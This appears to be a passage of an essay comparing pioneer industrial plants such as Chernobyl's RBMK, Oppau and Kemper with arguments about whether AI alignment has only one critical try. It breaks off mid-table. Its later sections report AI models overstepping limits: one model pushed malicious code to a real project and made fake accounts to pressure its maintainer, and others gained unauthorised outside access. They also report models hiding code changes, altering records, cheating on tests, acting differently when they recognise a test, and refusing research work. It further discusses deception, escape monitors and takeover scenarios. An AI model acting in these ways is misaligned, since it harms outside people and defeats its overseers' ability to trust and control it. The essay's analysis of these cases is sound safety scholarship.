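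The later version of the RBMK had 211 control rods, most of which entered the core from above. Most rods had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators pulled a rod out, the graphite took its place in the core and kept water from filling the channel. This made these rods more effective, because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does.

But the graphite was shorter than the core. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom before the absorber had gone far enough to compensate, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up for a few seconds. A rod also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

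The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Operators measured this with a rod margin, the amount of absorption still available in the core, counted in standard rods. The rules required a margin of at least 15 rods. Calculations after the accident gave these results for an emergency shutdown.

| Rod margin | What the shutdown did to k |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Reduced it strongly |
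| About 15 | Reduced it by less than the share of late neutrons in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Raised it for the first eight seconds |

### Ten years of warnings

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | An accident at Leningrad unit 1 destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity | Richer fuel and more automatic controls from 1976, but no faster shutdown |
| 1977 | The chief designer proposed that an emergency shutdown also insert short rods from below | Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl unit 4, never adopted it |
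| 1980 | The design institute listed conditions that made the reactor less stable, including a low rod margin | Analysts used the study for later Chernobyl units |
| 1982 | Fuel failed at Chernobyl unit 1 | Very limited changes at most |
| 1983 | Start-up tests showed that the rods could add power | None before the accident |

The official explanation of the Leningrad accident was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. But in 1976 a commission set up by the ministry in charge of the design recommended urgent work on the reactor's safety system. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The Soviet commission concluded from the papers on these proposals that the people involved had understood that the design was at fault. The operators of the other RBMKs did not learn the real causes, and the staff at Chernobyl were still unaware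 of them in 1986.

Secrecy between organisations was part of the trouble, but the regulator was also weak. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for designing the reactor. Unlike many American chemical firms, the Soviet organisations had kept records and studies that described the problem quite well.

The rod tests took place in November and December 1983 at Ignalina unit 1, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. This time the designers passed on their findings. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power could speed up the reaction, and that more thorough analysis would probably uncover other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely.

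The chief designer told the other organisations and every RBMK plant that restrictions would follow. He never imposed them, and the plants did not put his recommendations into their operating instructions. IAEA advisers found that many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

His recommendations would not have been enough anyway. He proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. The Soviet commission pointed out that an operator could obey both limits and still have a rod margin of only three to five. Expert groups reviewed the older RBMKs again in 1984, to bring them partly into line with newer safety rules, but ignored some of the features that later contributed to the accident.

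### The test of April 1986

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. After a power cut, a nuclear plant's emergency generators take time to start. The designers wanted to power the cooling pumps in the meantime with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while without steam. Engineers should have tested this before unit 4 entered service in December 1983, but they had not. A 1982 test at unit 3 had shown that the turbine could not supply adequate electricity for long enough, and engineers tried again in 1984 and 1985.

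| Time | Event | Heat output (megawatts) | Rod margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power | about 3,200 | 31 |
| 07:10 | The reactor is running at about half power | 1,500 | 13 |
| 14:00 | The grid controller in Kiev asks for a delay | about half power | – |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the reduction | about half power | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power collapses | 30 | – |
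| 01:03 | Power is steady again | 200 | – |
| 01:22:30 | Last full set of readings | 200 | 8 |
| 01:23:04 | Operators cut off steam to the turbine | 200 | – |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button | – | – |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show a rapid rise in power | above 530 | – |

The power collapsed while operators were switching from one control system to another, and the cause is unknown. Xenon, the same poison that had stopped the B Reactor, was building up and keeping the power low. The operators had to pull out more control rods to raise the power, and even then they reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. They changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead with the test.

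The operators probably did not know that the margin had fallen to eight rods, a figure calculated after the accident. The control desk did not display the margin, and a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. The operators also thought of the minimum as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had explained that a low margin made the void coefficient worse and could turn the emergency shutdown into a hazard.

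All eight main pumps were running, and four of them drew their electricity from the slowing turbine. As those four slowed down, less water flowed through the core and more of it turned to steam. Then someone pressed the shutdown button and the rods began to enter the core. Within ten seconds there were signs of a ruptured fuel channel. The chief reactor control engineer's log records that there were severe shocks and that the rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

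The IAEA's advisers wrote that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. They thought the steam likely contributed and the rods were probably decisive. They added that a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have started much the same accident.

The explosion killed two workers, and radiation killed another 28 within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The association, an industry body, cites a United Nations committee that attributed about 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal, and found no evidence of any other major effect on public health. Later deaths are harder to count because cancers caused by low doses of radiation look the same as other cancers.

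### Blaming the operators

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the accident came from an extremely improbable combination of rule-breaking by staff. They did not mention the fault in the rods. The agency's advisers found the account plausible and largely repeated it in their first report, INSAG-1. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear specialists also stressed human error when they reassured the public that nothing similar could happen in their countries.

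On 1 May 1986, five days after the Chernobyl explosion, V. P. Volkov, a researcher at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, wrote to the institute's director blaming the reactor's design rather than its operators. He identified the control rods and the void coefficient as the faults. He later sent the same explanation to the country's leaders.

By 1992 the advisers had changed their view of several supposed violations. No rule had forbidden running the reactor at such low power or with all eight pumps on, and the chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling system. But the operators had broken the rule on rod margin, and the advisers still thought they were badly wrong to improvise when the reactor was so far from its planned state.

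Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer at the time, disputed part of the revision. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the advisers were wrong to think the high flow rate had brought the water close to boiling as it entered the core. He had an obvious interest in the matter, since he had supervised the test. His objection doesn't affect the evidence about the rods, which comes mostly from the designers' own papers.

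### Chernobyl in the argument about AI

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky writes that the RBMK "almost worked", because these reactors ran for many years before one exploded. The engineers had a written theory, based on physics, of why that would not happen, and the control room had real handbooks. He thinks Soviet engineers knew vastly more about their reactors than today's AI companies know about their systems, and took their work far more seriously, but their design still failed.

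A commenter under the post replied that, before the accident, at least two specialists had independently calculated how an RBMK could explode in just these circumstances and had described it in classified reports. By this account, officials thought a technical fix was too expensive for so small a risk, so the manuals prohibited operators from getting close to those conditions. But the control room did not display the number operators needed to follow this rule.

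INSAG-7 supports much of this, including the known faults and the missing display. However, it does not mention the classified calculations. The Soviet commission instead assumed that the designers knew about the defects but had never worked out the possible consequences, and so did not realise that the defects could lead to disaster. The manuals were also less strict than the commenter suggests. They set a minimum rod margin but did not prohibit low power, and the IAEA's advisers thought that a margin of 15 did not guarantee safety if the rods were in the wrong positions.

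Yudkowsky is right that the engineers had a theory, but evidence had contradicted it before the accident. Measurements from the 1970s and newer calculations from 1980 conflicted with the calculation in which the reactor shut itself down. The RBMK is therefore a poor example of a danger that nobody could have learned about in advance. Some of the evidence never reached the people who needed it, as happened after Leningrad. The findings from Ignalina did reach the plants, but nobody acted on them.

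Oppau, which his post does not mention, fits his argument about new conditions better. The blasting had a long record of safety, but that record stopped being good evidence when BASF changed how it dried the fertiliser. Everyone at the works could see the new powder, but they lacked the theory to understand why it mattered. Better science might have prevented the explosion at Oppau, whereas at Chernobyl someone with authority needed to act on science that already existed.

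The cost of a fix explains only part of the delay. The new shutdown system that engineers later installed in every RBMK, which works in under 2.5 seconds, was surely expensive. But officials announced simpler measures less than six weeks after the accident. They doubled the minimum rod margin to 30 and ordered plants to keep the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which meant readjusting the switches that stopped the rods at the top.

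## What the plants have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases discussed so far. The last two were not the first of their kind. At Oppau, BASF had changed how it dried an existing product, and Chernobyl 4 belonged to a reactor type that had been running since 1973.

| Case | What was new | Largest earlier trial | What the trial missed | Spare capacity | Outcome | Repairable? | Later units better? |
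|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiOR, Columbus | Making oil from wood dust | Unit a fiftieth of the size | Trouble feeding wood, tar, part of the low yield | None known | 7% of design output, then bankruptcy | Unknown, money ran out | No second plant |
| Kemper | Gasifier and the systems around it | Pilot under a hundredth of the size | Wet lignite, leaking coolers, overloaded water system | No spare gasifier | Owner gave up on lignite after a year | Owner thought so | No second plant |
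| Hanford B | Full-scale plutonium production | X-10, about a sixtieth of the power | Xenon, which its staff overlooked | A third more tubes | Full power within five months | Yes, with more fuel | Yes, D and F started faster |
| Superphénix | Sodium cooling at this size | Phénix, a fifth of the power | Leaking storage tank, air in the sodium | Second wall on the tank | Under 7% of possible output | Mostly, after long stops | No second plant |
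| Olkiluoto 3 | First EPR begun | Smaller water-cooled reactors | Cracked pumps, loose metal in a reheater | No clear role | 14 years late, now runs fairly well | Yes | In China, hardly in France |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | First American AP1000s | Chinese AP1000s, unfinished when work began | Faults in American construction and supply | No clear role | 7 years late, now run well | Yes | Unit 4 started up faster |
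| Oppau fertiliser | Spray-drying | 10-gram tests, thousands of blasts in the older product | Looser, drier powder | Margin in the recipe | Over 500 dead | No | BASF changed the process |
| Chernobyl 4 | Little | Full-size RBMKs | Little, as tests had shown the main faults | Too few rods in the core | Explosion, 30 early deaths | No | Yes, after changes to the rods |

Problems in a plant's less novel parts often stopped it. Kemper's gasification reaction worked, but its cooler tubes leaked. Superphénix lost years to problems with a storage tank and a compressor, and Olkiluoto 3 lost months to problems with its pumps. Developers use a small trial to test the part they are most worried about, so they may learn little about the rest of the plant from a successful trial. The B Reactor is the clearest exception, because its problem was in the nuclear reaction itself.

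When a plant merely ran badly, its owner could usually have kept trying, and the decision to stop was financial or political. Engineers also learned from the disasters at Oppau and Chernobyl, but they could apply those lessons only to other plants.

### The failure rate depends on the standard

The failure rate in the RAND sample depends on how failure is defined. If it means operating below 85 percent of design capacity, 22 of the 43 plants failed (51 percent). With a threshold of 50 percent, ten failed (23 percent), and with a threshold of 25 percent, only three did (7 percent). The rate also varied by type of plant. Solids plants made up about a third of the sample but more than half of the failures at the 85 percent threshold.

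Where to draw the line between success and failure depends on what the owner needs. Investors in a shale-oil plant might lose money at 60 percent of capacity, but a government that wanted plutonium during a war would have been glad to get much less. If DuPont had built the B Reactor with only 1,500 tubes, and it had reached the 100 megawatts that Dale Babcock guessed, it would have run at 40 percent of its design power. It would have failed the 50 percent standard but still produced plutonium.

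The results also depend on when performance was measured. Merrow and colleagues looked only at the first year. Another RAND study, *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (Hess, 1985), found that innovative process plants typically took four or five years to fix basic performance problems. Some plants that failed in their first year may therefore have passed in their fifth.

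RAND did not record accidents, so none of these percentages is a rate of catastrophe. KiOR's plant missed even the lowest standard without any known disaster, and Chernobyl 4 was running at full power about a day before it exploded. The sample is also too small to reveal a rare danger. Even if none of the 43 plants had had a serious accident, the risk per plant could still be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

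### Several new parts at once

Suppose a plant runs only if all ten of its new parts work, and each has a 95 percent chance of working. If the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten work is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent.

| Number of new parts | All work, at 90% each | At 95% each | At 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
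| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

For a 95 percent chance that all ten work, each part would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

Independence means that the failure of one part doesn't change the chance that others fail. Failures in real plants are often not independent. One wrong number early in the heat and mass balances can make everything downstream the wrong size, and a team that misjudges its raw material may misjudge it for every step. Failures then tend to occur together, which makes a plant with no failures more likely. If a single cause determines whether all ten parts work, they all work 95 percent of the time. If one failure instead makes others less likely, the chance that all ten work is below 60 percent, but it can't be lower than 50 percent, because ten risks of 5 percent add up to 50.

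These limits hold only if each part is 95 percent reliable inside the finished plant. Testing the parts separately may overstate their reliability, since parts that work alone can interfere with each other. Kemper's water system, for example, could not handle both gasifiers running at high rates.

Backups protect much less against failures that share a cause. Imagine two pumps, either of which can do the job, each with a 5 percent chance of failing. Both fail only 0.25 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but 5 percent of the time if the same fault disables both. In 2011 a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, in Japan. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts the three as one accident because they had the same cause.

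### Statistics and stories

Plants with more new steps produce less, in both the RAND sample and Merrow's later collection. This is the best-supported finding, but the evidence that missing data leads to low output and overruns is nearly as good.

Nobody has tested the value of spare capacity, quick diagnosis or heeding warnings in the same way. They seem important because of how particular plants turned out, but each of the three has a counterexample.

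Extra tubes rescued the B Reactor, and a spare steam generator kept Russia's BN-600 running during repairs, but extra catalyst did not save Merrow's biofuels project. Physicists at the B Reactor also identified xenon within days, which surely helped. Yet Phénix ran well for most of the 1980s even though its staff had misdiagnosed two sudden power drops in the 1970s. Southern understood most of Kemper's faults but still abandoned the gasifiers.

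The histories of KiOR, the RBMK and the submersible *Titan* are full of ignored warnings, but those cases alone can't show how well a warning predicts failure. That would also require counting the warnings at plants that ran well. DuPont's George Graves kept a book of possible crises, most of which presumably never happened.

Suppose engineers give a serious warning at 90 percent of the plants that later fail and 60 percent of those that later succeed, and a quarter of all plants fail. Out of 1,000 plants, 225 would fail after a warning and 450 would succeed after one. A plant with a warning would have a 33 percent chance of failing, compared with 25 percent for all plants, even though investigators would find an ignored warning at nearly every failed plant. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

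### The bias in famous cases

Two of the eight cases in the table ended in disaster, but 25 percent would be an absurd estimate of how often plants explode, since Oppau and Chernobyl are well known because they exploded. The successes in Merrow's records are mostly anonymous, including the plant that worked after a 350,000-fold scale-up.

The lesson we draw from each plant also depends on the kind of record that survives. Much of what we know about KiOR comes from people who were suing it, and lawsuits are largely about who knew what and when, so they tend to uncover disregarded warnings. Most of the Hanford story comes from its engineers and physicists, who remembered a clever diagnosis and a wise precaution. If someone had sued over the B Reactor, we might hear more about the measurement that Babcock decided not to insist on at Oak Ridge.

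The RAND sample is less biased toward famous plants, but it still leaves out cancelled projects and perhaps some embarrassing plants. These omissions make new technology look better than it is.

### Accidents by age and generation

The safety of first units is a separate question from their output, and several sources address it by sorting accidents by the age of the plant. Engineers expect many machines to follow a "bathtub curve", in which failures are common at first, become rare, then increase again as parts wear out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Aging* puts the accidents at Fermi 1, SL-1, Chernobyl 4 and Three Mile Island 2 (a Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted in 1979) in the early part of the curve. Scientific American's *Atomic Weight* likewise reports that most problems at US reactors came in their first decade.

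This is weak evidence about first units. The number of reactors in the world grew sharply until 1990, so a large share of all reactors were young when most of these accidents happened. Young reactors also aren't necessarily novel, and Three Mile Island 2 and Chernobyl 4 both closely resembled reactors already running.

In the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, old age looks like the bigger danger. According to *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry*, a report by the insurance broker Marsh, operating mistakes cause most losses during a plant's first ten years. Losses then decline, but rise steeply once plants are more than 30 years old. *Lessons Learned from Major Accidents Relating to Ageing of Chemical Plants* (Gyenes and Wood, 2016) links about 30 percent of the major accidents in a European Commission database to ageing. Neither source separates pioneer plants from the rest.

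A later edition, Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974 – 2025*, examines the causes of about 80 of the largest losses. About 57 percent of the failed safeguards were management systems, such as procedures, inspection and training. RAND's predictors of low output are mostly technical, so poor output and serious accidents may have largely different causes. But Marsh ranks losses by property damage and leaves out deaths and injuries, and its list gives no information about plants that had no such losses.

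The nuclear industry has better figures over time. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at reactors and elsewhere in the industry, such as mines and fuel factories. The yearly number of accidents costing at least $20 million, divided by the number of reactors in operation, fell from the 1970s and dropped noticeably after Chernobyl. By 2015 it was about two or three per thousand reactors.

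Among accidents above the $20 million threshold, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest accidents became far more extreme. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the combined cost of all 174 accidents. Experience apparently made accidents rarer and the typical accident less costly, but did not limit the worst ones. Wheatley and colleagues note that better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the change.

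Early accidents changed later designs. The 1955 accident at EBR-I led to the principle that a reactor's chain reaction should weaken as its power rises. The first RBMK, which started up 18 years later, still violated this principle under some conditions.

The rate of core melts, like output, depends on what one counts. Rose and Sweeting count four at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one in 3,700. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,400 to one in 13,500. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately would give about one in 2,500. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gets one in 1,900 by counting ten melts, many of them at experimental reactors.

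Comparisons between generations of reactors have a further weakness. The OECD's *Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks with Those from Other Energy Sources* compares them partly by how often their cores would be damaged, which engineers usually calculate from the design. An American study in 1975 calculated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but Rose and Sweeting found a rate more than five times higher.

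Rose and Sweeting's count leaves out melts at experimental, demonstration and military reactors, including Fermi 1, which are the reactors closest to first units. The 17 fast reactors in the history by Cochran and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because they were not selected for having had accidents. Fuel melted in two of them. Even if all 17 had run for 30 years, longer than most did, that would be two melts in 510 reactor-years. At the rate for power reactors, one would expect about 0.14.

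The gap is probably too large to be chance, but novelty may not be its only cause. The EBR-I core melted during an experiment on its instability that operators would not have run at a commercial power station. Both accidents also happened before 1970, when there was less experience with reactors of every kind.

The most direct test of first units is a study of France's 58 reactors from 1997 to 2015, *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017). It focuses on automatic shutdowns and on events that triggered a reactor's safeguard systems, because operators can hardly hide either. The first reactors of a kind did not differ significantly from later ones on either measure.

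This is only slightly reassuring. The 58 reactors come in three sizes and six designs, so there are only a few first units, and most had been running for years by 1997. The newest and largest group reported more incidents of all kinds than the oldest group, and the French regulator attributed this to a more complex design that caused many incidents in the early years. All 58 are pressurised-water reactors, a well-established type, so even the first of each French design was much less novel than EBR-I or Fermi 1.

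## Whether the plant record applies to AI alignment

Plants can be evidence about AI only on the points that people dispute. Few of Yudkowsky's critics in this debate deny that a powerful misaligned AI could leave nobody able to try again. They mostly disagree with him about how much developers can learn before the decisive attempt, and so about how much of a "first" it would be.

### Objections to the claim, and the answers

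The best-known reply came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by trying things and seeing what works.

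Deception is a hard case for this view. Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't show up in advance, partly because a capable AI may behave well to fool its developers. Christiano replies that researchers can study this deception in weaker systems. Solving it would let them study the remaining problems, which they would otherwise never see.

He also concedes that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures, and that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. A plant that runs at 7 percent of capacity loses its owner money every day, whereas an AI that behaves well only because it is too weak to do otherwise might still sell well.

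Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, commented under Christiano's post that the "first critical try" framing downplays trial and error. He restated his view in 2026, in the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He thinks that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that earlier work on weaker AIs can change this probability substantially, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones.

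Carlsmith says in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that developers might catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from the attempt. He also says that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are close enough to the real ones. He thinks the worry about AI is mainly that no safe conditions will be close enough, which is a separate claim from the claim that there is only one try.

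Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he only ever denied that people would learn enough. But the critics' reading has some support in his 2022 list. One commenter who reread it judged Marks's paraphrase accurate and Christiano's mildly exaggerated, because the list is extremely negative about what people can learn from weaker systems.

Yudkowsky expects safe experiments to teach too little because they all involve AIs that can't win against humans. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Even if the person hasn't changed, they can tell which sum is worth stealing. He thinks it would be absurd to argue that conditions will change less in the step to superintelligence than they did when the Mars Observer went from NASA's laboratories to space.

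Marks wrote that this did not persuade him, because it shows how preparation can fail but doesn't address the best reasons to expect it to work. Another commenter cited research on forecasting, where people can usually learn something from similar cases, and argued that anyone who expects one future step to differ from all earlier ones needs to show why. Neither side has quantified how much of the plant record applies to AI alignment.

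Failure doesn't become more likely just because its consequences are worse. Removing a tightrope walker's net makes a fall more dangerous but doesn't change the rope. It may make the walker nervous, however, and Yudkowsky's argument similarly depends on the AI responding to its new position, or on other conditions changing at the same time.

Another critic objects to the word "first", arguing that the earliest general AI systems are too weak to disempower humanity, so developers will have aligned many of them before any is strong enough. The decisive system would then be better called the last try. The disagreement is partly about terms, since Yudkowsky defines the critical try by what the AI can do, regardless of how many systems came before it. But the objection matters for the comparison with industry, because the tenth plant of a familiar type usually runs much better than the first.

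### Is the next model a pioneer or a follow-on plant?

A new step in a plant is one that nobody has used commercially. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a training stage or control measure that no developer has yet relied on for a model in ordinary use.

By that standard, the next model from a large AI company is mostly a follow-on plant. Its developers will have used most of its training methods in earlier models, which many people have already tried to break. But if it is much bigger than its predecessors, it has at least one new step, because Merrow and colleagues counted a large scale-up as a kind of unproven technology.

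The first model able to take over would probably have more. Most of the entries below come from the commenter on *Irretrievability* who defined "critical" and "first" separately.

| Possible new step | Why earlier models might not prove it |
|---|---|
| A changed architecture or training method | Developers may have tested it only briefly or at small scale |
| A real opportunity to take control | Weaker models never had one |
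| Long operation among many copies of itself | It meets ideas and arguments that no test contained, and may change its aims |
| AIs checking work that people can't follow | People could still check earlier work themselves |

It would not make sense to put the new steps in AI alignment into RAND's equation, because its weights describe reactors and conveyors. Still, every plant in RAND's sample that ran at less than 40 percent of capacity had four or more new steps.

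The same commenter writes that a new model rarely differs from the last one in just one thoroughly tested way. Instead, developers lightly test a batch of possible improvements, combine them, try the combination at small scale and then scale it up. Many owners of the plants RAND studied also introduced several new steps at once, and in Merrow's later records even a new combination of proven steps lowered output.

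Christiano disputes that developers will ever face a drastic jump in capability. In his view, no foreseeable way of building AI requires developers to align a weak system and then hope the alignment holds in a vastly stronger one, because training continues as the system gradually becomes more intelligent. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends this argument to a series of AI systems, each comparable to a follow-on plant.

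The chain might start with AIs that can do research tasks that would take a person 12 months, and whose work people can still check. Developers would ask them to build a system that is trustworthy on 24-month tasks. That system would build the next one, and so on, so no AI would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. Several weaker AIs could supervise a stronger successor by grading its work together. They could also ask it to forecast past events while withholding the outcomes.

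Commenters under the essay doubt the first link in the chain of AIs. They argue that a trustworthy research AI is already a large part of what people are trying to build, and that training can be only as good as the grading. One recalls an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to write convincing arguments about alignment, whether or not they are correct. The essay's author replied that the first AI in the chain needn't be much smarter than people or do much more work than they can evaluate.

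The risks of small steps also add up. The commenter who listed the possible new steps expects several critical attempts in a row, and points out that if two independent attempts each had a one-third chance of failure, at least one would fail 56 percent of the time. Ten generations that each had an independent 95 percent chance of success would all succeed only about 60 percent of the time, the same as ten new parts in a plant with those odds.

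But generations of AI are unlikely to be independent. If one method of alignment works several times, it is more likely to work again, and the essay's author thinks partly aligned AIs could make each successor more reliable than the last. However, an AI with a hidden fault could also pass it on to a successor it helps design, which a faulty pioneer plant can't do.

### Whether results carry over to stronger models

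Small trials did not give plant owners enough information to make new steps perform like established ones. Some results from AI research are more encouraging, though most concern models much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky worries about.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow range of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in other languages and in programming. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage research. They confirmed no cases, though two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to do the work.

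Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even with no further progress on alignment. The article itself argues against this optimism.

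Progress on a known problem does not guarantee progress on the next one. In earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in made-up scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. A later post on the Alignment Science blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It also describes newer failures, including models that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Kemper's engineers similarly found new faults every few months as they fixed the old ones.

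The most detailed recent evidence comes from an accident during testing. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The test ran with real internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

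AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when they told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test (AISI, 2026).

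So the model's answers to questions were a poor guide to what it would do when it had a task to finish. Results from one kind of test did not transfer to the other, even though the model's abilities had not increased. A developer who relied on the answers would have been in much the same position as BASF's chemists, who could learn little about a silo from a 10-gram test.

AI researchers have one large advantage over plant engineers because they can rerun the same model from the same starting point, changing one sentence at a time. Nobody could repeat the Kemper plant's first year with drier lignite. AI researchers can therefore find common faults easily. If each run of Mythos 5 had an independent 9-in-43 chance of misbehavior, a test of five runs would miss the problem 31 percent of the time, but a test of 20 runs would miss it only about 1 percent of the time.

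Rare faults take more runs to find. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, researchers need about 30,000 runs, and those runs must reproduce the conditions that cause it. A million runs in which a model has no real opportunity to take control would not show what it does when it has one.

None of these studies isolates the effect of capability, because the models they compare also differ in training. They are useful mainly for finding out which methods fail early.

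### Whether misalignment comes in degrees

A plant can make 90, 60 or 7 percent of its intended output, and its owner can decide how much is enough. Much of what people call misalignment is also a matter of degree. One commenter under the essay on plausible optimism complains that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Users may find this annoying, but they can check the code and try again.

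Developers have also found and acted on more serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the real internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a new monitor that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company checked its recent internal tests and found that models had made use of other wrong settings but had not compromised any outside system.

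Christiano and Carlsmith expected failures like these, which people survived and responded to. The response was much faster than the one to the RBMK's faults, which lasted more than a decade. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI published its findings a week later. But detection was patchy. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January, which the company identified only in August. It then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A model that had seriously tried to avoid detection might have been harder to find.

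The important question for Yudkowsky's claim is whether a model that could take over would try to. A takeover attempt seems more like a plant explosion than like low output. RAND's output figures don't measure how often plants explode, and a falling rate of cheating may not indicate a lower chance of a takeover attempt either. Cheating and takeover attempts would be connected if the same flaw caused both, but nobody has established that this is the case.

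*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that early AIs don't have to be good enough to hold absolute power. Most people would fail that standard. One of the author's college friends, who seemed kind and ethical, said that, given the choice, he would kill everyone and replace them with computing material that experiences maximum pleasure. The author thinks it would be enough for the AI to follow instructions reliably on research tasks much like those it was trained on. Yudkowsky agrees that many errors would be survivable, but thinks a fatal one is likely anyway.

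How severe an error is also depends on everyone else. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs could disempower humanity.

| Which AIs would have to act | What else it would take | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | Nothing | People should aim never to let any AI get this powerful |
| Several AIs together | A way to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
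| Several AIs separately, within a short time | A shared trigger, such as a war | Harder still, because cutting off communication wouldn't prevent it |
| Several AIs separately, over a long time | Repeated failures that people don't correct | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to react |

If people can avoid the situation in the top row, one misaligned AI need not be fatal, because other AIs could help to stop it. But these backups may share the same fault if they come from the same company or were trained with similar methods, just as one flood can disable two pumps. Yudkowsky also argues that superintelligent AIs would do better by making a deal with each other than by protecting people, and that if a plan to balance AIs against each other failed, nobody would get to try another.

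### Models that recognise a test

A distillation column has no way to tell a trial run from normal operation. The commenter who listed the possible new steps considers this a huge difference between AI and almost every other field of engineering. He compares a capable model to a spacecraft whose software sets one variable to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are aboard, and uses it in calculations that nobody can inspect. (Some Volkswagen diesel cars did detect emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to, and measurements on the road exposed the difference.)

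In AISI's October study, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the lower attack rate comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

An invented example shows how awareness alone could produce such a result.

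| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks when it takes the situation to be real | 20% of runs | 20% of runs |
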